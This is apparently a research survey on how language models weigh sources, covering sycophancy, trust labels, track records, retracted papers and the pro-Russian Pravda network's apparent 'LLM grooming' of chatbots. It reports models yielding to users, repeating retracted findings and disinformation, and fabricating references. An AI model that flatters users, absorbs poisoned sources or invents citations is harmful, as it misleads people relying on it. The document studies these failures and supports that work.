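Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that on factual questions, models adopt dubious claims from their prompts mostly because they treat every claim in a prompt as evidence and give the user's unsupported opinion too much weight. In their view, sycophancy, the tendency to try to please the user, explains less of this behavior.

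They took questions that two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) had answered correctly, and added a sentence supporting a wrong option. The models changed their answers far more often when the sentence cited an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it gave the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often as its stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, although it should have mattered if they were trying to please the user.

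These newer models therefore do weigh sources, but resistance to the user is a poor measure of how well they do it, because a model that ignores all suggestions will ignore a medical journal as well as a discredited website. In a further test, where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. The type of source therefore changed Opus's adoption rate by 6 points and Sonnet's by 20.

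Instructions against sycophancy also made models agree less with reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. This drop was larger in models whose agreement with the user fell more (a correlation of 0.87 across the four models).

The two kinds of agreement also depend on some of the same weights. The researchers identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Setting them to zero made the models less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers searched again using only claims from credible sources, they found about a third of the same weights, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the search for sycophancy. The overlap is large but far from complete, so it may be possible to reduce one kind of agreement without the other.

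### When the label decides the verdict

A model can also rely too much on a source's reputation. Some automated fact-checkers attach a trust label to each piece of evidence. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped the labels "high" and "low" without changing the evidence or the source names. The model had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and to report its confidence and whether it needed to search for more evidence.

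Swapping the labels changed 4% to 23% of the confident verdicts of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The swap changed 16% to 50% of those of Veri-R1, a smaller model trained specifically to verify claims. Confidence and requests for more evidence almost always changed in the sensible direction, so the models had understood the labels.

Su and colleagues hold that labels should affect only confidence and searching, never the verdict. This is too strict a standard for source reputation. If the only evidence for the marrowleaf claim comes from a site with a low label, "insufficient evidence" is a reasonable verdict, and most of the changes were switches to or from that verdict. One of their examples concerns the claim that mourners at the funeral of the politician John Lewis did not practise social distancing. Raising the label of a Facebook page that said they had kept their distance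 changed a model's verdict from "supported" to "refuted", the correct verdict. A rational reader would have moved in the same direction, but hardly as far as the model, which went from 95% confidence in one verdict to 95% confidence in the other.

Other reversals, which made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test, are harder to defend. In a Qwen3 model with further training, three-quarters of them happened when the swap lowered the labels of all the trusted sources at once. Losing trust in all the evidence is a reason to doubt the verdict, but it doesn't justify adopting the opposite one.

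Stating the rule in the prompt made the problem worse by the researchers' standard, raising the rate of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, in one case from 9% to 20%. However, the prompt also advised the model to ask for more evidence when only low-trust sources were available, and nearly all the changed verdicts in the comparison that rose to 20% involved "insufficient evidence". Training on each claim with both sets of labels and the same correct verdict reduced the problem in four of six settings for the 4-billion-weight model, but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

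### Warnings that lower trust in everything

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace chat threads in which several sources estimated a quantity, such as a company's customer retention rate. One analyst disagreed with the others and described a sensible method. In some versions, the analyst discredited themselves by reporting impossible statistics, such as a margin of error more than fifty times too small for the sample.

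The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others).

If the others say 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model settles on 60%, the influence is 22/33, or 0.67.

When six models reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, they identified the impossible margin of error at least 95% of the time. But in the chat thread, the analyst gained about three-quarters as much extra influence from impossible statistics as from valid ones. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the figures looked suspicious but still decided to give the analysis significant weight.

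The researchers then added either an instruction to check that the statistics were consistent or a checklist of the exact errors to look for. The table shows the analyst's influence first with impossible statistics, then with valid ones.

| Model | No instruction | Check statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
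| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produce blanket scepticism. This is mostly true of the simpler instruction, which reduced Sonnet's trust in valid statistics by 0.17 and in impossible ones by 0.15. A warning like this would make a model doubt the medical journal about as much as the health website.

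The figures for the checklist are more encouraging. It widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models. GPT-5.4's trust fell by 0.22 for the impossible ones and only 0.04 for the valid ones. Opus also became fairly selective with the simpler instruction. Models can therefore doubt the right source to some extent, but most need to be told what error to look for, and a user who already knew that would have little need for the model's help.

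### Why the results differ

Learn2Discern found almost no sensitivity to reliability, while Schuster and colleagues found a consistent ranking of sources. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights. The tasks also differed. Schuster's models chose between two sources on a subject they had no prior information about, so a slight preference was enough to show up in the results. In Learn2Discern, one source contradicted the model's own answer, and all the sources were news sites. GPT-4o likewise scored only 0.06 in Learn2Discern but preferred Britannica to 4chan 90% of the time.

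Descriptions such as "a subject expert" or "a standard textbook" already present the source as good. If the prompt only names a minor news site, the model has to recall what it has learned about the site and then use it. Asking for a rating first makes the model do this explicitly. A percentage needs no recall, but the model still has to use it to decide how much weight to give the source. Gemma 4 31B did this well, and its much smaller relative E2B hardly did it at all.

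Newer models may also be better. In tests with nearly the same wording, the two GPT-5.6 models responded to stated reliability, while GPT-5.4 barely did. But the tests differed in other ways that weaken the comparison. Ravikiran and Vohra chose the wrong option at random and asked most of their questions in Indian languages, while Shapira and colleagues used the wrong option that another model found most plausible. A model can reject an absurd option whoever recommends it, so the source has less influence when the wrong option is chosen at random. Learn2Discern tested models on real websites, but its newest model is GPT-5, and no one appears to have repeated the test on GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.

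## Prompts that show which of a source's past claims were right

When a prompt states a source's accuracy as a percentage, the reader doesn't have to estimate it. More often, as with the health website and the fact-checkers' reports, a reader sees a series of claims and learns which were right. To use this record, a model has to estimate the source's reliability, decide whether that estimate applies to the new claim, and adjust its answer. Most recent models can tell which of two sources has the better record, but they differ greatly in how much the record affects their answers.

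### Recognising the better record without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios in which sources make conflicting reports, for instance about where something is. In the main test of reliability, later checks had confirmed 7 of one source's 8 earlier reports and 4 of the other's. The researchers then swapped the two histories and changed nothing else.

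The formula for a coin of unknown bias gives the better source's next report an 80% chance of being right and the other's a 50% chance. If the two sources contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the better one. A reader who has to choose should therefore always side with the better source, and swapping the sources' histories should reverse every answer, a change of 100 percentage points. The table shows seven of the models.

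| Model | Identified the better source | Change in answers after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 100% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 0 points |

GPT-5.4 also barely responded to stated reliability, but it responded far more to whether reports rested on independent evidence. The Qwen models often responded to something irrelevant. In a separate test, the order of the reports changed the older Qwen3.5 27B's answers by 44 points.

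Changing the prompt can partly correct this neglect of the record. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the sources' histories rose from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5 27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6 27B. Arranging the facts by source made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. Qwen3.5 9B, a smaller model, ignored the histories with every prompt. The two larger models evidently had the information they needed but didn't treat it as a reason to prefer one answer.

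### From river levels to fevers and spirits

In these scenarios, the new report resembled the old ones. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested whether a source's record on one subject affects how much a model trusts it on another. Two men in an invented village, Oren and Teo, forecast the state of the river each week. The prompt lists their forecasts for 20 weeks next to what happened. One man is right 18 times and the other 10, and Guan alternates which man has the better record.

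One of the forecasters then makes a claim, and the model rates from 0 to 100 how likely the claim is to be true. Some claims are new river forecasts. Others come in eight pairs that explain an event in the village, one by a natural cause (the summer fever starts in the goat pens) and the other by a spiritual one (the spirits of the burial ground send it). The table shows how many points higher each model rated a claim when the better forecaster made it. For the last column, the models answered as lifelong residents of a village where everyone believes spirits exist.

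| Model | New forecasts | Other facts about the river | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Spiritual causes, as a resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | not tested in full | 22.7 | −0.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
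| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Guan doesn't compare the models with an ideal learner, but the coin formula gives a rough standard for the new forecasts. A reader who would otherwise call the question a toss-up should give the better forecaster's next forecast an 86% chance of being right and the other's 50%, a gap of 36 points. Four of the six models were within about seven points of that gap. GPT-5 may have miscounted. When asked for the better forecaster's score, it answered 14.25 on average instead of 18, and a score of 14.25 would justify a gap of about 19 points.

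Five models also applied the forecasters' records on the river to claims about natural causes, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the records as much weight for fevers and cracked bells as for the river. When the better forecaster explained that he read a marked post in the water every morning, these five models still gave his claims about natural causes 12 to 26 points more credence than the other man's. That is probably too much, since reading the post would make him more accurate about the river but not about subjects like fevers or goats. Perhaps the models took his record as a sign that he was careful in general.

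The models extended almost none of this trust to claims about spirits. Their low initial ratings for these claims, 0 to 7 points, may have left little room for a difference. Even so, if the better forecaster were as reliable about spirits as about rivers, his word should raise a rational reader's belief in a yes-or-no claim from 5% to 25%. The resident version left more room, since the models rated the spiritual claims between 26 and 63 before anyone endorsed them. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and, less clearly, DeepSeek, but disappeared in Qwen.

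The models that kept the gap seem to have treated the record as irrelevant to claims about spirits, which is defensible. Sonnet's answers as a resident support this reading. It gave the better forecaster's spiritual claims 21 points more credence than the other man's when he told the villagers that a river spirit showed him the future, but only 2 points more when he credited the marked post. In the versions where the models did not answer as a resident, crediting the spirit instead of the post reduced his advantage on natural causes in every model, by about 5 to 18 points, although his forecasts were just as accurate.

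The differences in the table combine extra trust in the good forecaster with lost trust in the bad one. For the health website, only the lost trust matters, and it may spread further than extra trust does. Guan cites research showing that children generalise more readily from a person's incompetence than from their expertise. The bad forecaster in the experiment was right half the time, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions but isn't the record of a habitual liar.

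### Trust that breaks and recovers

Guan's prompts gave the models the whole record at once. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tracked how trust changed as the record grew, in a game where distrust costs money. Four players are locked in a room, and each knows one part of a four-part password. A player can pay a coin to check another part, or submit a password. A player who submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits one, a random player dies. Three players are copies of the model being tested, and the fourth is a program that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule.

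Chen measured trust by how rarely the model paid for checks, compared with a version of the same model that remembered nothing from earlier games. Most runs lasted 11 games, so by the last game the model had a summary of the ten earlier ones. No one told the model when the fourth player had been wrong, so it had to infer this from a disagreement over an answer or the death of a teammate. The table shows the average number of checks per game, leaving out games in which the fourth player was wrong.

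| Model | No memory | Fourth player always right | Fourth player wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models learned to stop checking reliable teammates. After a teammate made one early mistake, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not cut back its checks at all over the next ten games, while Opus and GPT-5.1 cut back partly. Sonnet checked no more than it did without the mistake. But when the fourth player was right for three games and then wrong for two, Sonnet's checks rose from 2.2 to 2.9 per game, and Opus's rose from 1.3 to 2.5.

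Suspicion also spread to players who had done nothing wrong. Compared with runs in which the fourth player was always right, Gemini 3.1 Pro made roughly 0.8 more checks per game on that player when it was the culprit, and 1.4 more on everyone else. Chen describes Gemini and GPT-5.1 as concentrating on the culprit, but bases this on the fourth player receiving a larger share of their checks than in runs without memory. Some of the extra checking may be reasonable, since a teammate's death shows that the password was wrong but not always whose part was wrong. A similar reaction to the health website would be to trust every health site less, including the good ones.

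Chen doesn't compare the models with an ideal learner, but argues that they don't simply count failures. When the fourth player failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that player, compared with 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. A learner who only counted failures would treat the two records alike, and one who gave recent games more weight would be more suspicious after the later failure. But the averages for the second schedule include three games played before the second failure. By a rough calculation, this could explain more than half of the difference in Opus and about a third in Sonnet. Each schedule had only ten runs, so the finding is tentative.

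### The right amount of caution

The best amount of checking in Chen's game is unknown. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios simple enough to calculate the best decision exactly. In each, the model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on its work, check it, help it improve or take over. The prompt states the costs and how the partner behaves, and the model sees the results of at most two earlier decisions before making its last one. The best decision has the lowest expected cost over the remaining stages, given everything the model has seen.

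GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios, compared with 57% to 82% for the other six models. Another test used 36 pairs of histories, and in most pairs the difference between the two histories should have changed the decision. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept their decision in every pair, but Sonnet chose the best action for both histories in only 86% of pairs. In one pair, the partner had either succeeded or failed under an ordinary contract. The best response was to keep that contract after a success and switch to one that rewards performance after a failure. Both models were correctly more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

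Models also paid to check when it wasn't worth the price. In 32 such scenarios, Sonnet checked in 29 and Gemini in 26. One of these checks cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by only 0.046.

These mistakes weren't all due to misjudging the partner. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also ran a version that gave the models the exact probabilities an ideal learner would have reached. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, so it evidently had trouble deciding what to do even with an ideal estimate of the partner's reliability.

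The rules of a scenario can also determine how widely a track record should apply. In one scenario, a partner does two kinds of job, and the prompt says that its reliability at one is independent of its reliability at the other, so failure at the first should not change trust in it at the second. The overall scores don't show how often models wrongly extended distrust from one kind of job to the other.

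### When nobody marks the past answers

Real records seldom have every claim marked right or wrong. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge past claims themselves. The prompt contains five earlier exam questions with each peer's answers, followed by a new question and the peers' answers to it. In the first experiments, one peer was always right and the other always wrong.

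Ordinary training, which rewarded only the final answer, taught small models to judge their peers' arguments but not to use the peers' records. The researchers showed this by switching the two peers' behaviour on the new question, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when peers gave their reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell only from 86% to 81% on mathematics and rose slightly on programming.

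Epistemic Context Learning prevents this by splitting the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and identifies the most reliable peer. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers and its own assessment of the peers, but not the history. Training rewards it separately for identifying the right peer and for giving the right final answer. The researchers trained two small Qwen models this way and had larger models follow the two steps without further training.

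The table shows results on 90 questions from a broad exam, with four peers. One peer was always right, and the other three gave deliberately wrong answers. In the last column, the peer with the perfect record was wrong on the new question.

| Model | No history | Two steps, record holds | Two steps, record misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 83% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83% | 88% | 78% |
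| GPT-5 mini | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 98% | 67% |

The drop in the last column confirms that the models now used the record, but it doesn't show that they overused it. By the coin formula, a peer that has been right five times out of five is 86% likely to be right again. Gemini 3 Flash answers these questions correctly 86% of the time without help, so it is reasonable for it to side with the peer in about half of their disagreements.

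Zhou and colleagues' exam mixes subjects, though they didn't test transfer between subjects separately. In one example, the earlier questions include ones on accountancy and a Tang dynasty poem, and the new one is about sound waves. The models therefore used a peer's record in some subjects to judge its answers in others, which helped because each peer was equally reliable in all of them.

A model that marks the answers itself can only catch errors it recognises. The trained Qwen3 4B named the right peer 97% of the time on the broad exam but only 53% of the time on a harder science exam. A related benchmark in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation because it defines trust as how often a peer's past answers agreed with the model's own. By that definition, a website that shares the model's misconceptions would look reliable.

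### The accuser and the accusation

In the party game Werewolf, villagers try to find the wolves among them, and the wolves lie. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another, all from games between language models. They gave 40 open models, with 1 to 120 billion weights, a villager's view of the game so far. Each model rated how much the accuser and the accused seemed like wolves, from −3 to 3, and then reported how the message changed its view. The number of past claims varied from game to game, and nobody marked them true or false.

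The models weighed both the accuser and the accusation. When the accuser was a wolf, suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.96 points if the model trusted the accuser and 0.14 points if it didn't. Models with up to 4 billion parameters still became 0.30 points more suspicious of the accused when they distrusted the accuser. Those with 30 billion or more became 0.12 points less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the accuser.

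Yang and colleagues don't calculate an ideal response, but its direction is fairly clear. Wolves know who the other wolves are and usually gain by accusing villagers, so an accusation from a known wolf should make the accused look more innocent. The larger models moved in that direction, but only slightly. The small models behaved like the models in Guo and colleagues' study that followed a source declared to be always wrong.

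The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. The researchers didn't control which accusers a model trusted, so distrusted accusers may also have made weaker accusations. The models also saw their own earlier rating of each player before reporting the change, which may have anchored their answers.

### Exposing a source after the model has accepted its claim

In most of these experiments, the model sees the track record before it judges the claim. No one appears to have published the reverse, in which a model accepts a source's claim, learns that the source is unreliable, and then faces the same question again. Shapira and colleagues come closest in design, because in one version of their test the model answers before the prompt introduces a source. But that source then challenges the model's answer, so the test never discredits a source the model has already relied on. Chen's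 players get new puzzles in every game, so after a teammate is exposed in one game, they have no old answer to revise in the next.

Guan's village would suit the missing experiment. Teo could first say that the fever starts in the goat pens, and the model could rate the claim. The next message would contain the log showing that Teo is right half the time, and the model would rate the claim again. An ideal reader would reach the same final credence whether the log came before or after the claim. A model might not, because its first rating remains in the conversation and it may keep the second one close to it. The experiment would also need a control with an equally long log in which Teo does well, since some models lower any rating when a user returns to it.

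We could infer little about training from a good result. These experiments show that some models have learned to infer a source's reliability from its record in the prompt and apply that to a new claim. During training, the model usually processes the article about marrowleaf tea without the fact-checkers' reports beside it, and no step requires it to decide whether to believe the article. GPT-6 Sol could follow a track record perfectly in a prompt and still absorb a discredited site's claims during finetuning. The tag experiments support this, since the bad tag's record had a clearer effect in the prompt than through the weights.

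Researchers could test this by putting the weeks of the river log and the two men's claims into separate finetuning documents, then asking the model about the claims with nothing else in the prompt. If the model answered as it does when the log is in the prompt, the same ability would be operating in training. If it didn't, developers could try to transfer the ability with Penman's teacher-and-student method, giving the teacher the source's record instead of a label.

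## What chatbots in use do with retracted papers and disinformation sites

The forecasters in Guan's village exist only in the prompt, so Guan controlled all the information the models had about them. Studies of chatbots in everyday use lack this control because they test real sources. Most of these studies cover either scientific papers that journals have retracted (withdrawn after publication because of errors, fraud or breaches of ethics) or a network of pro-Russian websites.

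### Which retractions models have learned

A model that hasn't learned of a retraction lacks an important reason to doubt the paper or its authors. But a model can learn of a retraction without discounting the source, just as it can learn one of the six corrections to the health website without trusting the site less.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without web access on 161 retracted papers that had attracted heavy attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given a paper's title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B recognised 16% and DeepSeek R1 recognised 12%.

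The models' answers reflected some information about the retractions, not just guesses. All three recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at these rates would have coincided on fewer than one. When Thelwall asked about some 34,000 papers still in good standing, the models called them retracted in only about 0.1% of the usable answers. But the models' information was vague. Gemma attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity partly to fabricated data, while the journal's notice said that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

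The prompt may have kept the models from using some of what they had learned. They often answered that nothing in the supplied text indicated a retraction, so they may have checked the abstract instead of their memory.

Training text probably contains much more about retracted findings than about their retraction. According to *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, 115 of 120 sampled retracted papers were still available, but only 98 had at least one public copy clearly labelled as retracted. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* found that the most popular retracted papers had received 2.5 times as much attention as their retractions.

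Most companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how often a commercial model was trained on a paper with its retraction notice and how often without it. The OLMo models are an exception because their developers publish the training text. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model confidently repeating an invalidated finding. Researchers could search that model's training text for the correction.

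### Repeating a retracted finding

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini grade 217 papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or in doubt. The model graded each paper 30 times on a British scale from one to four stars. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the papers averaged three stars or more.

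The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model therefore seems to have responded much more to a retraction in its prompt than to one it might have learned about in training. Other models showed a similar pattern with disclaimers on training documents. The comparison is rough because a retraction notice also contains very little research to grade.

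The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. It called the claim true in 44% of its answers, partly true or consistent with research in another 22%, and false in only 1%. It affirmed, for example, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The only fossil of this species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

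The model consistently expressed doubt about only five of the claims, three of which were about COVID-19. It may have learned these corrections from the large amount of text about the pandemic, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful about the subject.

These figures aren't error rates, because a finding can be true even if the paper that reported it was bad. They also don't show whether the retractions had any effect, because the study didn't test claims from sound papers. If GPT-4o mini affirms 90% of those claims, the retractions had some effect, but if it affirms only two-thirds, they had none.

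To find out whether a model repeats a finding from a paper it knows was retracted, researchers need to ask it about both the finding and the retraction. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, came close to this when they tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, a list of relevant papers, a summary of the retracted paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. The table gives the number of papers, out of 15, for which a tool answered all five questions correctly, and the number it included in an overview or list without a warning.

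| Tool | All five answers right | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools are made for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that they did badly because they rely on databases that their makers don't update often enough. If so, the fault lies in what the tools look up, not in how their models weigh sources. The test in the second column is lenient, since a tool could pass by leaving the paper out for any reason. The totals also don't show how often a tool recommended a paper and then, a few questions later, correctly said that the journal had retracted it.

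Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. The questions took the form "Which study concludes that...?", so naming the retracted paper was correct, and the test was whether the chatbot added a warning. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them, or 62%. Grok 3 did so in 32 of 69, or 46%. DeepSeek-V3 found only one of the papers and made up references in 82 of its answers.

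Whenever ChatGPT-4o's answer mentioned a retraction, it also included advice to treat the data cautiously. When an answer gave no warning, the model may have lacked information about the retraction, or it may have had the information and left it out. Thelwall's two studies already contain most of what researchers would need to distinguish these cases. Researchers could take the 14 papers that all three open models identified as retracted and ask the same models, in a new conversation, whether the papers' findings are true.

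### Papers by an author with many retractions

The closest real case to the health website's unchecked claims is the work of Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and others asked 21 chatbots which papers on a list of 132 had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Boldt, 50 were papers of his that were still in good standing, and 32 were by other people called J. Boldt.

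On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly called almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. His record apparently made this error more likely, as one would expect if the chatbots discount papers by source.

The chatbots may instead have reacted to topics that resembled those of Boldt's retracted papers, since the namesakes probably worked on other subjects. A better comparison would use papers by other researchers on the same subjects and in the same journals. Some of the chatbots may also have searched the web, in which case the result is weak evidence of what they learned in training. And because the chatbots only identified papers as retracted, their answers don't show whether they would treat the findings as true.

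How much a reader should doubt Boldt's remaining papers depends on what he did wrong. *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns* examines a series of his papers that lacked evidence of ethical approval. Missing approval gives a reader less reason to think an author's other results are false than fabricated data would.

Three months later, the researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again, partly with a shorter prompt. This time the chatbots described some papers as "worth double-checking" or as high-risk. Metze considers such hedging useless. It is useless to someone who needs to know whether a journal has retracted a paper, but it would be a sensible warning about an unretracted paper by an author with dozens of retractions.

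### A network built to be found by machines

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian news sites, unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. It republishes material from Russian state media and similar sources in dozens of languages. In 2024 it published about 3.6 million articles, but hardly anyone visits the sites. Several research groups therefore suspect that the network is meant to influence chatbots, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

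NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives the Pravda network 7.5 points out of 100. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim once neutrally, once as someone who assumed it was true, and once as someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. In 56 answers, they linked to a Pravda article that made a false claim.

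*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures a few weeks later. The researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

Part of the difference comes from the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's asked for help with disinformation, and a chatbot that complies may be following instructions without treating the claim as true. NewsGuard defends these prompts by saying that some people use chatbots this way, which is a good reason to include them in a safety audit but not in a test of source reputation. The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even with a caveat. One such answer began "According to an article on Pravda EN" and said that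 Ukrainian fighters had "reportedly" burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Attributing the claim is better than asserting it, but a reader who has never heard of Pravda EN can't tell from the name that the source is unreliable.

### When only the bad source has written about something

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable pages are scarce. Three of their prompts were about widely debunked claims, five came from NewsGuard, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to prompts in the last two groups. If the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, they should have cited it on well-known subjects too.

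This is reasonable evidence against successful grooming, though the study is small and the network could be targeting data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt this, because the sites republish pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately.

But a data void explains only why a chatbot finds nothing except Pravda articles, not why it uses them. A reader who discounted the network would say that no reliable source had reported the story. The chatbots behave like the models that repeated an answer found only on 4chan.

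The chatbots also tended to question the claim but not the site. Four of the 34 answers used Pravda links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly called the Pravda site it cited a source of disinformation. About two-thirds either said the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation campaigns, and the remaining third presented the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports". DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) similarly found that ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda material without disclosing the network's ties to Russia, even though their source lists included reports documenting those ties.

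Later audits had mixed results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. In an answer about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT explicitly doubted a claim because of its source, noting that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

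Most of the successes are less informative, because a chatbot can debunk a well-known falsehood just by finding a fact-check of it. Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others have also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Alyukov and colleagues' obscure prompts test discounting better, because they concern claims too minor for anyone to have debunked.

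Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, report that the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in answer to three of 20 ordinary questions, each time citing Pravda sites or other Russian state-affiliated media. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in 4% of its answers to similar questions. But three out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 36%, so the increase may be partly chance.

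### Sources that change their names

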